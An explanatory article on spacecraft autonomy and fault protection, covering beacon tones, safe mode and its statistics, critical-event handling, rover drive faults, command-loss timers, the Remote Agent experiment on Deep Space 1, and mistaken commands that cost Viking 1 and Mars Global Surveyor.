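The spacecraft had a link between standby mode and the urgent tone, but the team never enabled it. In three tests in April 1999, the onboard software chose a tone, and the receiving engineer did not know which to expect. The receiver identified the tone correctly, but it was "interesting" every time. The experiment showed that the radio and the receiver worked, but it did not test whether the spacecraft could detect a real emergency and signal for help.

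### Antenna hours and unused summaries

The team planned one eight-hour contact and one four-hour status check each week for the extended mission, which began after September 1999. DeCoste and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing the status checks with half-hour tone contacts and skipping every other eight-hour contact.

| Contacts in four weeks | Without tones | With tones |
|---|---|---|
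| Eight-hour data contacts | 4 (32 hours) | 2 (16 hours) |
| Four-hour status checks | 4 (16 hours) | 0 |
| Half-hour tone contacts | 0 | 4 (2 hours) |
| Total | 48 hours | 18 hours |

Replacing the status checks and skipping some data contacts was projected to save 30 antenna hours, worth $18,248, every four weeks, along with some of the staff time spent on routine data. Replacing the status checks alone would save 14 of those hours. The other 16 depended on skipping data contacts, and the mission had not yet decided how many it could skip.

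The team could skip contacts safely only if it trusted the summaries, and during the main mission it did not rely on them to determine the spacecraft's condition. DeCoste and colleagues considered the summaries adequate but listed several practical problems. Each episode's record contained only ten readings, taken two minutes apart. The team had spaced them widely to keep a sensor with repeated false alarms from filling the memory, so false alarms also reduced the detail available about real faults. The planned update would take 20 readings six seconds apart and limit how many times one sensor could trigger a record.

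The summaries were also hard to access. They were in a custom database that was difficult to search, and the main tools for viewing them were on the experimenters' own workstation. So the engineers responsible for the spacecraft had little reason to use them, especially when they still had the ordinary data. From June 1999 to May 2000, Deep Space 1 sent tones almost every week and kept running the summary software.

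### Making sure someone answers

A tone is useful only if someone reads the message it triggers. During the experiment, the receiving station passed each tone to JPL, where the team forwarded it by email or pager. Sherwood and colleagues proposed matching the method to the urgency, with email for routine tones, a pager for significant events and perhaps an automated phone call for emergencies. Someone would have to acknowledge every notification within a time set by the mission.

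If nobody acknowledged the tone, the system DeCoste and colleagues describe would keep contacting people on a list of team members until someone did. One unavailable engineer would then be much less of a problem, but frequent false alarms would train people to acknowledge messages without reading them carefully. An acknowledgement also shows only that someone received the message. On Deep Space 1, that person would still have had to request antenna time by hand.

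### New Horizons asleep

New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, was the first mission to use hibernation with beacon tones in normal operations, according to SpaceNews. For most of its journey it hibernated, with much of its equipment switched off, and sent a tone once a week. It has eight tones, one for good health, which the team calls "green", and seven for problems of increasing urgency.

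New Horizons' autonomy software is more closely tied to fault protection than Deep Space 1's tone software was. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) describes the 126 rules the software had at launch for judging the probe's condition. When a rule detects a problem, the software can correct it, send a tone to alert the operators, or put the probe into a safe state. The probe can therefore respond to an urgent fault without waiting for the operators.

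A weekly tone is fast enough only for problems that the probe can survive for much longer than a week. A fault might go unreported for a week, and in June 2026, when the probe was about 9.5 billion kilometres from Earth, its signal took 8 hours and 52 minutes to arrive. Recovery takes time too. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, reports that even with the probe at Pluto, about half as far away, the team expected to need around four days to recover from an unfamiliar type of fault.

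Hackett, Bilén and Johnston (2019), in *Investigating a Demand Access Scheduling Paradigm for NASA's Deep Space Network*, cite an estimate that the tones saved New Horizons about 80% of its antenna time. A tone contact took 1.5 hours instead of eight, and for much of the journey it could use a 34-metre antenna instead of a 70-metre one. The probe transmitted its tone for 36 hours at a time, so controllers could listen whenever an antenna was free.

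New Horizons woke from its longest hibernation on 23 June 2026, after 321 days. NASA (2026) reports that every weekly tone had been green and that the probe followed commands stored on board the previous July to wake, in good health. This is good evidence that the tones can replace routine checks on a quiet, well-understood spacecraft. It is weaker evidence of how well they work in an emergency, since none occurred.

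### Requests that book an antenna

Even after a tone has reached the right person, the spacecraft needs a large antenna on Earth. NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft from California, Spain and Australia, had 14 antennas for about 40 spacecraft in 2023. Missions negotiate the antenna schedule months ahead. When the team running NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe discovered material erupting from the asteroid Bennu in 2019, it could not easily change the contacts planned for the following weeks.

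JPL has been developing a system called demand access, in which a tone books the antenna. It works as follows:

1. Schedulers reserve blocks of time on the large antennas without assigning them to particular spacecraft.
2. A smaller "queuing antenna" listens to each spacecraft in turn, at times that the spacecraft has stored on board.
3. If a spacecraft needs contact, it sends a tone during its turn. Software assigns it a reserved block, between 30 minutes and two hours before the block starts.
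4. The spacecraft tries to make contact in the next block. If it fails, it keeps its data and tries the one after that.
5. If both attempts fail, it sends the request again.

The ground does not confirm that it has received the spacecraft's request, because a reply would take too long to cross deep space and would also need a large antenna. The spacecraft has no confirmation of a booking until the ground answers during the block, so it must keep its data until then.

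The request can report a fault or a scientific discovery, so onboard science software can use it to get extra radio time as well as a better place in the downlink queue. If no tone arrives, each mission follows its own rules for how to respond.

#### What sharing gains

Suppose seven spacecraft each need one contact a week. Under a fixed schedule, each gets a particular day and may have to hold a new discovery for almost a week. If they instead share seven contacts spread across the week, any of them can use the next free one, and the total antenna time stays the same.

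Hackett and colleagues simulated up to ten small spacecraft exploring asteroids. Each made a discovery about once a week and had a health problem about once a month, at random times. When several spacecraft shared contacts with Earth, the average delay between collecting data and starting to send it fell by about half. Sharing 1.5 contacts per spacecraft per week also gave better results than a fixed schedule of two per spacecraft.

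Sharing works less well when several spacecraft need help at once, as they might after a solar storm. *A Demand Access Paradigm for NASA's Deep Space Network* (Dhamani, Johnston and Lucena, 2021) describes a prototype that served requests in the order they arrived, so an urgent request could wait behind one that was interesting but not urgent. The researchers suggest giving some tones or missions priority but leave the choice open. Priority by urgency seems the obvious choice, provided the network has common definitions of the tones or a limit on how often a mission can use the highest level. If each mission defines its own tones, this kind of priority gives teams a reason to label more of their requests urgent.

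By 2023, JPL and Morehead State University in Kentucky had tested the main parts of the system separately. The university's 21-metre antenna detected tones from a spacecraft radio on the ground and forwarded them to JPL. In other tests, the scheduling software assigned reserved blocks in response to simulated requests. Sanchez Net and colleagues had not yet connected the antenna to the software. They had hoped to demonstrate the system in flight that year with Lunar IceCube, a small Moon probe, but were looking for another mission.

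## Stopping to wait for people, and when not to stop

A spacecraft can send a tone to signal that it needs help, but some faults would destroy it before anyone could answer. Fault protection has to act first, by repairing the fault or putting the spacecraft into safe mode. During a few events, such as entering orbit, stopping would lose the mission, so engineers have to decide in advance when the spacecraft must carry on.

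### From a bad reading to safe mode

NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to practice at JPL, gives the spacecraft responsibility for a fault only if the ground cannot practically respond or if the fault needs a response within two weeks. People handle slower faults, and they also diagnose every fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation afterwards.

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a fault that people on Earth could not have handled in time. Cassini, the NASA probe that orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, had a valve that let high-pressure gas into its fuel tanks. If the valve had failed to close, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth, more than an hour after the failure.

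A program called a monitor looks for such a fault by comparing each reading with a threshold. One bad reading may be a glitch, so the monitor commonly responds only after a set number of bad readings in a row. Perseverance's limit was 25 missing radio pings, which took about 100 seconds to reach. With a limit of one, the rover would have reacted in about 4 seconds, but any stray missing ping would have set off the response. The right limit depends on how quickly the fault can do damage.

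Counting repeated readings does not help if a broken sensor keeps giving the same wrong one. NASA's guide therefore requires simultaneous, independent detections before software takes a drastic step on evidence that one bad sensor could produce. Such steps include cutting off the downlink, swapping hardware irreversibly and using a lot of propellant.

The software then tries the mildest response first. If a subsystem such as the radio can fix itself without disturbing anything else, it does so. Otherwise, the main computer takes over. For the stuck valve, the computer might repeat the command to close, then shut a second valve, and enter safe mode only if the pressure keeps rising. Each response normally switches itself off after its last step, so a false alarm cannot make it repeat forever.

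To keep fault responses predictable, designers assume that only one fault happens at a time. The software treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the original fault. This is usually reasonable, but the software may misdiagnose a second, unrelated fault that occurs in the minutes the response takes.

### What safe mode keeps running

Safe mode ends the current script and switches off the instruments and other nonessential equipment. It turns the spacecraft to keep temperatures safe and power available, and it typically switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but doesn't need precise aiming.

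If the spacecraft cannot meet all its needs at once, NASA's guide puts the safety of the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. Engineers may still be able to rescue a silent spacecraft if it receives commands, but they may be unable to help one that can only transmit, even if they learn exactly what is wrong.

The spacecraft should be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. It does not restart an ordinary script by itself, which gives people time to find out whether the script caused the trouble. It must also keep a record of which monitors and responses were active, and when, so that engineers can reconstruct what happened.

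Safe mode is a program on the main computer, so it cannot run if the power fails. Separate hardware measures the voltage and, if it drops too far, disconnects non-essential equipment. This keeps the most important memory powered until the computer can start its own recovery.

NASA's guide says that a false alarm should never endanger the spacecraft, though during critical events this is only a goal. The rule is hard to meet because safe mode relies on backup equipment and orientations that the spacecraft may rarely use. The guide reports "numerous instances" at JPL in which supposedly redundant systems failed to switch to the backup when the main system stopped working. Engineers therefore have to test the switch to the backup as well as the backup itself.

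Europa Clipper launched with a flaw of this sort. Cangahuala and colleagues explain that its software could mistake bad data from a motion sensor for good data, which might have made some of the fault protection ineffective. Near the Sun, the probe could then have drifted out of its intended orientation, and parts of it could have exceeded their temperature limits. The team adjusted a timer that detects loss of the Sun, and also scheduled commands to force the probe back to its intended orientation after certain activities. A later software update fixed the flaw.

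During Europa Clipper's first year, its fault protection made a few local repairs but never had to respond system-wide. That is a good sign, but it also means no real emergency had yet tested the spacecraft's safe mode in flight.

### How often spacecraft stop, and for how long

*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) analyses a database that Imken and other colleagues had compiled. The database covers 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989.

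In their model, the average time between events is 245 days, and the average recovery takes about 56 hours. The chance that a spacecraft enters safe mode within t days of the last event (or the start of the mission) is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/227.9)^0.867)

This gives about 16% for 30 days, 39% for 100 days and 80% for 400 days. Because the exponent 0.867 is less than 1, the risk is highest just after an event and then slowly declines. Spacecraft may be more fragile just after an event, but pooling data from different spacecraft could produce the same pattern. A few troublesome spacecraft would contribute many short gaps between events, and reliable ones would contribute a few long gaps.

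Teams complete nearly three quarters of recoveries within 72 hours, but the data fit better if about 5% of recoveries belong to a separate group that takes around nine days. A mission that plans only for the average would be badly unprepared for a nine-day recovery.

Recoveries take up about 1% of a mission on average (56 hours in every 245 days). Pujari and colleagues also simulated a six-year Mars orbiter with a contact every three days, so the team might not learn of a problem until the next contact. To be 99.7% sure of setting aside enough time, planners would have to allow for 82 to 85 days out of action, almost 4% of the mission.

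These lost days matter most to spacecraft with ion engines, because safe mode turns the engine off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that the missed thrust can end a mission if too little time or fuel remains to make up for it. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) simulated spacecraft that have to keep correcting their orbits. Those with conventional thrusters used more fuel when recoveries took longer. For a low-thrust spacecraft near the Moon, the researchers found no workable plan with longer recoveries, because its engine was too weak to catch up.

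Faster recovery is therefore valuable, and teams rehearse it. In 2007, close to Cassini's flyby of Saturn's moon Iapetus, a power switch tripped and left the spacecraft temporarily unable to send data. The team recovered nearly all the science, which NASA partly credits to a rehearsal held the year before.

The recovery was still awkward because the team had to change Cassini's course before it had finished restoring normal operations, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*. Safe mode had switched off the spinning wheels that the probe normally used for some of its turns, so it had to make those turns with thrusters. Engineers sent commands in real time to set up the engine firing.

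### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, New Horizons was ten days from its only visit to Pluto. The team was loading the script for the flyby, a single list of commands covering 7 to 16 July. The backup computer already had a copy, and the main computer was writing its own to permanent memory while compressing science data that the team wanted to keep.

According to Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The onboard software switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. *Pluto Probe Suffers Glitch 10 Days Before Epic Flyby* reports that controllers lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. When they noticed the silence, the overload had happened about four and a half hours earlier, and any command they sent would take just as long to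 arrive.

NASA concluded that a timing flaw in the commands was the cause, and that neither the hardware nor the software had failed. JPL's guide does not require fault protection to guard against operators' errors, but here the general-purpose response worked even though it had not been written for this mistake.

The probe left safe mode on 5 July, but the team chose to do no science until 7 July. Alan Stern, who led the mission, wanted everyone to concentrate on reloading and checking the flyby script. Much of the lost science was therefore a deliberate sacrifice by the team, made after the probe had stopped safely.

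New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations (about 6%) planned between 4 July and the end of the close flyby. The lost observations included 16 long-range camera images, three of them for navigation, and four atmospheric measurements from so far away that the instrument's team did not expect to detect anything. None was necessary for the mission's main goals, and the most important observations would be made from about 100 times closer.

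A three-day stop on 13 July would have been a disaster, so the flyby script ran in "encounter mode". If the computer reset in that mode, it would restart and rejoin the script in about seven minutes instead of entering safe mode. The planners accepted that the spacecraft might miss a few minutes of the flyby, so they scheduled every observation for the highest-priority goals at least twice, far enough apart that one reset could not spoil both.

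### Cassini's 96-minute burn

*Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA report, defines critical events as sequences that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals. Entering orbit is an example. On 30 June 2004, Cassini had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes so that Saturn's gravity could capture it, and it would have flown past the planet if the burn had been too short.

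During Cassini's Saturn orbit insertion burn, the spacecraft's signals took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. When controllers saw the burn begin, only 12 minutes of it remained, and a command sent then would have arrived 72 minutes after the burn ended. Harwood (2004) describes the probe as running entirely on stored instructions in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn*. Spaceflight Now reported that the team had sent its last command more than three days earlier.

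Morgan's account of fault protection draws on the requirements for Cassini itself. They treat an ordinary script and a critical sequence very differently.

| | Ordinary script | Critical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of fault protection | Reach a safe state and wait for commands | Complete the event on time |
| A repair that does not affect the planned work | Runs alongside it | Runs alongside it |
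| A repair that conflicts with the planned work | The software may cancel the script | The sequence waits until the repair is finished |
| After the repair | People decide whether to restart | The spacecraft continues by itself |

Until the critical event is over, completing it takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft. The usual safe-mode response, which cancels the script and waits for people, can be overridden. NASA's guide also lets engineers disable particular monitors or responses during the event. This keeps false alarms from interrupting it, but a disabled monitor can't respond to a real fault either.

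Cassini's engineers had to revise some of these responses after launch. A regulator controlling the helium that pushed fuel into the engine had begun to leak. The engineers had earlier accepted the risk of this failure because they thought it too unlikely to design for. They changed how the probe would pressurize its tanks for long burns and rewrote the onboard responses to high and low pressure. The burn succeeded, and Cassini spent the next 13 years in orbit.

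### A rule for stopping or continuing

The choice comes down to comparing the risk of carrying on with the loss from waiting. Let r be the chance that carrying on destroys the spacecraft, V the value of the rest of the mission, and W the value lost by waiting. If safe mode removes the risk, then stopping is better than carrying on when

r × V > W

Suppose the rest of the mission is worth 1,000 points and a monitor raises an alarm. The alarm has a 20% chance of being genuine, and a genuine fault has a 10% chance of destroying the spacecraft if nothing is done. Carrying on therefore has a 2% chance of losing the spacecraft, which is an expected loss of 20 points.

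A quick repair would remove three quarters of the risk, leaving an expected loss of 5 points. The interruption would add nothing to that loss in quiet cruise, 3 points during a flyby and 10 during an orbit-insertion burn. Safe mode would mean losing 1 point in cruise, 900 during the flyby and 950 during the burn.

| Situation | Carry on | Repair and resume | Safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet cruise | 20 | 5 | 1 |
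| Flyby | 20 | 8 | 900 |
| Orbit insertion | 20 | 15 | 950 |

Safe mode is best in cruise, and a quick repair is best in the other two cases. During the burn, the repair is only slightly better than carrying on, and if the interruption lowered the score by more than 15 points, the spacecraft should ignore the alarm. That is why a fast restart, like the seven-minute one on New Horizons, is valuable.

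Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but some of the answers don't depend much on them. Safe mode would still be by far the worst choice during the burn even if the risk were ten times as high. The answer in cruise depends more on them. If the risk were a tenth as high, the repair would have an expected loss of 0.5 points, less than safe mode's 1, which supports trying mild responses first.

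Engineers do this calculation beforehand for each phase of the mission and build the answer into the software, so the spacecraft doesn't have to do it when the alarm goes off.

### What ends a rover's drive

A rover on firm ground can usually stop and lose only the distance it would have driven. Its software can therefore end a drive on much weaker signs of trouble than would justify interrupting an orbit insertion.

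*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, uses "fault" to mean anything that interrupts a drive command. Many faults are routine. Every self-driving session should end with a "cutoff time" fault, because the rover drives until its time runs out. A "no path" fault usually means the rover found an obstacle and correctly stopped instead of driving over it. A simple count of faults would therefore make the rover look much less reliable than it is.

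Other stops limit what the rover can do. In March 2024, it entered terrain so cluttered that its navigation software often could not find a safe route. For about two months, people had to plan its drives, and could plan only as far as they could see in its images. The 35 drives they planned averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 on the mission's self-driving sols.

The rover also stops if it tilts or slips too much. Slip is the share of wheel motion that produces no progress. When Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero Crater in autumn 2024, loose ground on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees ended many drives, even after the team raised the slip limits. According to Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, drivers tried going backwards and across the slope before reaching firmer ground. At another site, slip exceeded 94%, which means the rover moved less than 6 centimetres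 for each metre its wheels turned. The science team gave up on the rocks there and went elsewhere.

#### When stopping damages the brakes

One way of stopping could damage Perseverance's steering motors and their brakes. When a motor stalled against a rock, its brake sometimes closed while the motor was still springing back. Engineers allow each motor only five of these "hard brakes" in its lifetime, and one motor had three within 156 sols.

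The cause was a circuit in which two brakes shared one control channel, so the stalled motor's brake could not close until its partner's motor had also stopped. The team stopped driving while it investigated, then changed the settings so that a gentler response would begin before the software declared a stall. Verma and colleagues found several later cases in which the old settings would probably have caused another hard brake.

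#### Losing track of position

Perseverance measures its movement by visual odometry, which compares successive pictures of the ground. The method has worked 99.83% of the time, but it needs recognizable features. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground with very few features, where visual odometry failed 34 times and ended two drives early. Those 34 failures were 42% of all its failures up to December 2025.

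For the third drive, the team switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's design should let it free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without progress. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck. Failures continued over the first 26 metres, but the rover then reached ground with more features, and the measurements returned to normal.

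Relaxing the rule was reasonable because the team knew its purpose. Failed odometry is dangerous mainly because it can hide slipping, and the team had separate evidence that serious slipping was unlikely and a limit on how far it could go.

### Finding the rover on an orbital map

Even successful odometry adds a small error with every step, so the rover's position estimate becomes less reliable the farther it drives. The rover needs an accurate position to avoid the dangerous areas that people mark on a map. Matching its surroundings to pictures from orbit removes the accumulated error, but people on Earth have traditionally done the matching.

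In February 2026, Perseverance corrected its own position estimate on board. After driving itself 159 metres, it took five pairs of pictures, converted them into an overhead view and matched that view to an orbital map the team had sent in December. A second test two weeks later also succeeded. Maimone and colleagues expect the method to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan, without stopping for people to confirm the rover's position.

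The calculation runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation. Engineers found at least 46 bits that could flip from 1 to 0 within seconds. They blocked off the affected memory and set the program to run at least twice and accept a position only if two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres.

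This check worked in the first February test. One run failed because of a memory error, the next two agreed, and the rover accepted their answer. But agreement protects mainly against random errors. Both runs use the same pictures, map and matching method, so if two patches of ground look alike from above, the program could make the same mistake twice.

The two successful tests show that the method can work on Mars, but they are too few to show how often it picks the wrong place. A wrong position could be worse than an uncertain one, because the rover would keep driving instead of stopping.

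### When Earth goes silent

Safe mode works only if the ground team can eventually reach the spacecraft. If the spacecraft cannot receive commands, waiting will not help, so most deep-space probes carry a command-loss timer that resets with every command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft treats the silence as a fault on board and tries to restore the link, for example by switching to another receiver or antenna, or by changing its orientation.

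When commands stop getting through, the fault may lie outside the spacecraft. Morgan lists broken ground antennas and radio interference among the possible causes, along with failed hardware, a badly aimed antenna and a command that switched off the receiver by mistake. The spacecraft often cannot tell which of these has happened, so it works through the available remedies. Most fault responses stop after a limited number of steps, but this one repeats until a command gets through, because people cannot help before then and stopping would gain nothing.

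The team has to choose how long the timer runs. A short timer limits the time lost if the receiver fails, but it can also run out when the spacecraft is healthy and the problem is on Earth.

Europa Clipper came close to this in January 2025. Its five-day timer was due to run out on the morning of Sunday 12 January. On the evening of Tuesday the 7th, the Eaton fire broke out near JPL, and by the next morning managers were evacuating the laboratory. A blizzard had closed the mission's second control centre, at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, on Monday and Tuesday, but the centre reopened on Wednesday.

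On Friday the 10th, staff in Maryland reset the timer to 14 days. Without the reset, a healthy spacecraft would have entered safe mode that Sunday, for the first time in its mission, while many of the people needed to recover it were dealing with evacuations or the loss of their homes. JPL's control rooms for the mission came back online on the 14th. The team had already cancelled the engine firing that would aim the probe at Mars, which was planned for the 11th, and did it on the 30th instead.

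Cangahuala and colleagues write that the mission preferred a short timer so that a spacecraft problem would quickly trigger safe mode. The team had considered ground failures before launch, but Cangahuala and colleagues conclude that it could have given them more weight when forecasters first warned of high winds. Lengthening the timer took only a command, but someone had to be able to send it before the existing timer ran out.

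## Overriding the machine and catching wrong commands

People on Earth can change a spacecraft's orders, but they cannot stop a decision it has already carried out. A live veto, in which someone can block a decision before it takes effect, would require the spacecraft to announce each decision and wait for a reply. Perseverance's planner revises its timetable about 16 times per sol. When Mars is farthest away, a message and its reply take about 45 minutes, so approving every revision would take about 12 hours of each sol, even if the link were always open and people answered at once.

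The delay also makes people's own mistakes harder to fix. If an engineer notices an error ten minutes after sending a command, the correction will reach the spacecraft ten minutes after the faulty command. Designers therefore have to decide how people can control the software without a veto, and how closely the software should check the commands people send.

### Control without a live veto

Remote Agent, an experimental program, ran Deep Space 1 for short periods in May 1999. The arrangements for that experiment show what can replace a veto, and JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* describe them in detail.

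The ground team set limits in advance by giving the program goals such as "thrust the ion engine for at most 12 hours", and could edit those goals by command. The rules for operating the spacecraft were in a separate model that engineers could read.

A permission can also expire. When Remote Agent switched the ion engine on, it also issued a back-up command to switch it off. This kind of limit works even if the radio link fails, because nobody has to send anything. (The command-loss timer uses silence in a similar way, to start a response instead of ending an activity.)

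If the limits were not enough, the ground team or the spacecraft's fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. A small manager program in the ordinary flight software carried all messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. To end the experiment, the manager cut off those messages and then stopped Remote Agent, so the shutdown required no action from Remote Agent itself.

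The ordinary flight software kept running while Remote Agent operated, so it could resume conventional control. Earth Observing-1's team also returned to conventional control after a software fault. Remote Agent's team could also limit the program's freedom without switching it off, for example by writing a plan on Earth and having the program only carry it out.

Remote Agent and fault protection could both respond to the same fault. The engineers set Remote Agent's alarm thresholds slightly lower so that it could respond first. If it did not fix the problem quickly enough, fault protection would end the experiment and take over.

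### Two days in charge of Deep Space 1

Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, the navigation software, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches. It had three main parts. A planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn goals into a schedule. An executive turned the schedule into commands and monitored their effects. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and suggested repairs.

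The original test would have begun with a 12-hour trial of running a plan made on Earth, followed by six days of planning on board. In March 1999, the project ruled out switching the camera off and limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so the team compressed the six days into two. An unrelated fault on 6 May put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. With only one week left for the experiment, the project skipped the 12-hour trial.

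*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the test, which began on Monday 17 May at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The first surprise came almost immediately, when the planner searched for a schedule differently than it had in rehearsals. The engineers later found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids from the one on Earth. The planner was therefore solving a slightly different problem, but its plan was still correct.

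For the next problem, engineers deliberately made the camera's power switch appear stuck. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on. It photographed the asteroids, turned the spacecraft and started the ion engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team realized that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and Remote Agent was mostly healthy too, so the main sign of trouble was the missing command. An agent that is stuck can look just like one that has nothing to do, unless its operators have predicted what it should do. The team could notice the problem because it had a list of predicted commands and ran a copy of the planner on Earth.

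Rayman (1999) explains in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the team waited to end the experiment because the spacecraft was safe and they did not want to destroy evidence of the cause. They sent several commands to learn more about the program's state, and some of the responses provided clues. Signals took more than 13.5 minutes to travel to the spacecraft and back. Late that afternoon, the team ended the experiment, and Remote Agent's own back-up command turned the engine off.

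Waiting for clues made sense because an ion engine pushes so gently that a few extra hours of thrust were unlikely to do serious harm. With a conventional engine, the same delay could have ruined the spacecraft's course.

### A signal at the wrong moment

The cause was a timing bug in the executive, where two tasks took turns and signalled to each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct the failure, which went roughly as follows:

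1. The first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. None had, so it prepared to sleep until one did.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent the signal.
3. The first task had already made its check, so it went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. The second task waited for an answer, which the first would send only after waking up.

Each task was now waiting for the other, so neither could continue. The programmers could have prevented this by making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

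The bug had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, including more than 300 hours of testing the whole system. To trigger it, the signal had to arrive in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, and the testers could not control that timing. Even 3,000 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in a thousand on the test computers, and the rate could differ on the spacecraft, where other programs could change the timing. JPL adds that the testing had focused more on Remote Agent's model of the spacecraft than on the underlying program.

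In 1997, Havelund's group tested one part of the executive with a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which a simplified version of the tasks can run. It found five errors, including one with the same pattern as the later failure. Building the simplified version took about 12 working weeks, but each search took at most 20 seconds. The group was evaluating the tool, not approving the software for flight. After the study ended, the programmers wrote the code that later failed.

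After the failure, the group started looking for the bug on a Friday afternoon, without being told where it was, and found it by Sunday morning. That speed is impressive, but the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some members recognized the pattern from 1997. A search before the flight would have had to cover much more code.

### Finishing with the bug still on board

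By late Tuesday afternoon, the Remote Agent team had found the cause, and it quickly wrote a patch. The team also spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives.

The project's managers approved the new experiment but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. The bug was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did. A hurried patch might have introduced a problem nobody had prepared for.

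The second experiment, on Friday 21 May, had a different fault. A message confirming a change in the ion engine's state never arrived, so Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Its record of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state, but this did no harm, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives.

The experiment met every objective, which showed that each function could work in flight but not how often it would fail. Nayak and colleagues believed that the experiment had made NASA missions more willing to use highly autonomous software. However, in the talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012), one of the developers, called it a technical success but a "political disaster" and noted that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

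### Three antennas turned from Earth

In other cases, the software carried out mistaken commands from people. Such commands to Viking 1, Mars Global Surveyor and Voyager 2 all affected how an antenna pointed, which cut off the link people needed to correct the mistake.

Viking 1, a NASA lander, had been on Mars for more than six years when the ground team sent it new battery-charging software in November 1982. The upload overwrote data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and the team never regained contact. The lander could have blocked the mistake if it had prevented battery updates from changing the antenna data. A protected copy of the old data, loaded automatically after a long silence, might have repaired the damage.

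#### Mars Global Surveyor

A mistake in June 2006, during Mars Global Surveyor's tenth year, led to the loss of the NASA orbiter five months later. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the mistake to a harmless difference between two numbers.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were supposed to store identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the emergency antenna direction in both systems but entered it with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect. When the team later tried to remove the difference, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. The mistake disabled the limits on solar panel movement and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.

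On 2 November 2006, a routine command to move the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection flagged the panel's drive as stuck and turned the orbiter to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight. When the battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not supply enough power alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so the ground team could not see the problem or correct it.

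The orbiter had several safeguards, but the upload had disabled one, and fault protection made the situation worse. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* says the emergency response did not check whether the new orientation would keep the spacecraft at a safe temperature. The review board was preparing to recommend that missions test their emergency modes for overheating and review unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.

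Reading the memory back after the June upload might also have saved the orbiter. A full readout had revealed the original, trivial difference, and another readout at any time in the next five months could have revealed the serious one.

#### Voyager 2

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometres away, and at that distance the error stopped it from returning data or receiving commands in the usual way.

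Voyager 2 had a safeguard that did not depend on detecting the mistake. According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), the probe resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the error.

The team restored contact sooner by using an antenna in Australia to "shout" a command strongly enough to reach the misaligned probe. It took 37 hours to learn whether the command had worked, and data began arriving again on 4 August. If the shout had failed, the reset would probably still have limited the loss to about three months of data.

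### Correcting a person's aim

The AEGIS software on Curiosity also corrects people, but much more narrowly. The ground team sometimes wants ChemCam's laser to hit a feature only a few millimetres wide, but the laser might miss because their 3D map of the rover's surroundings has limited resolution and the mast cannot point perfectly.

AEGIS can correct errors of a few milliradians, according to the research abstract reprinted in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). An error of 3 milliradians moves the laser spot by 9 millimetres on a rock 3 metres away, enough to miss a 5-millimetre vein.

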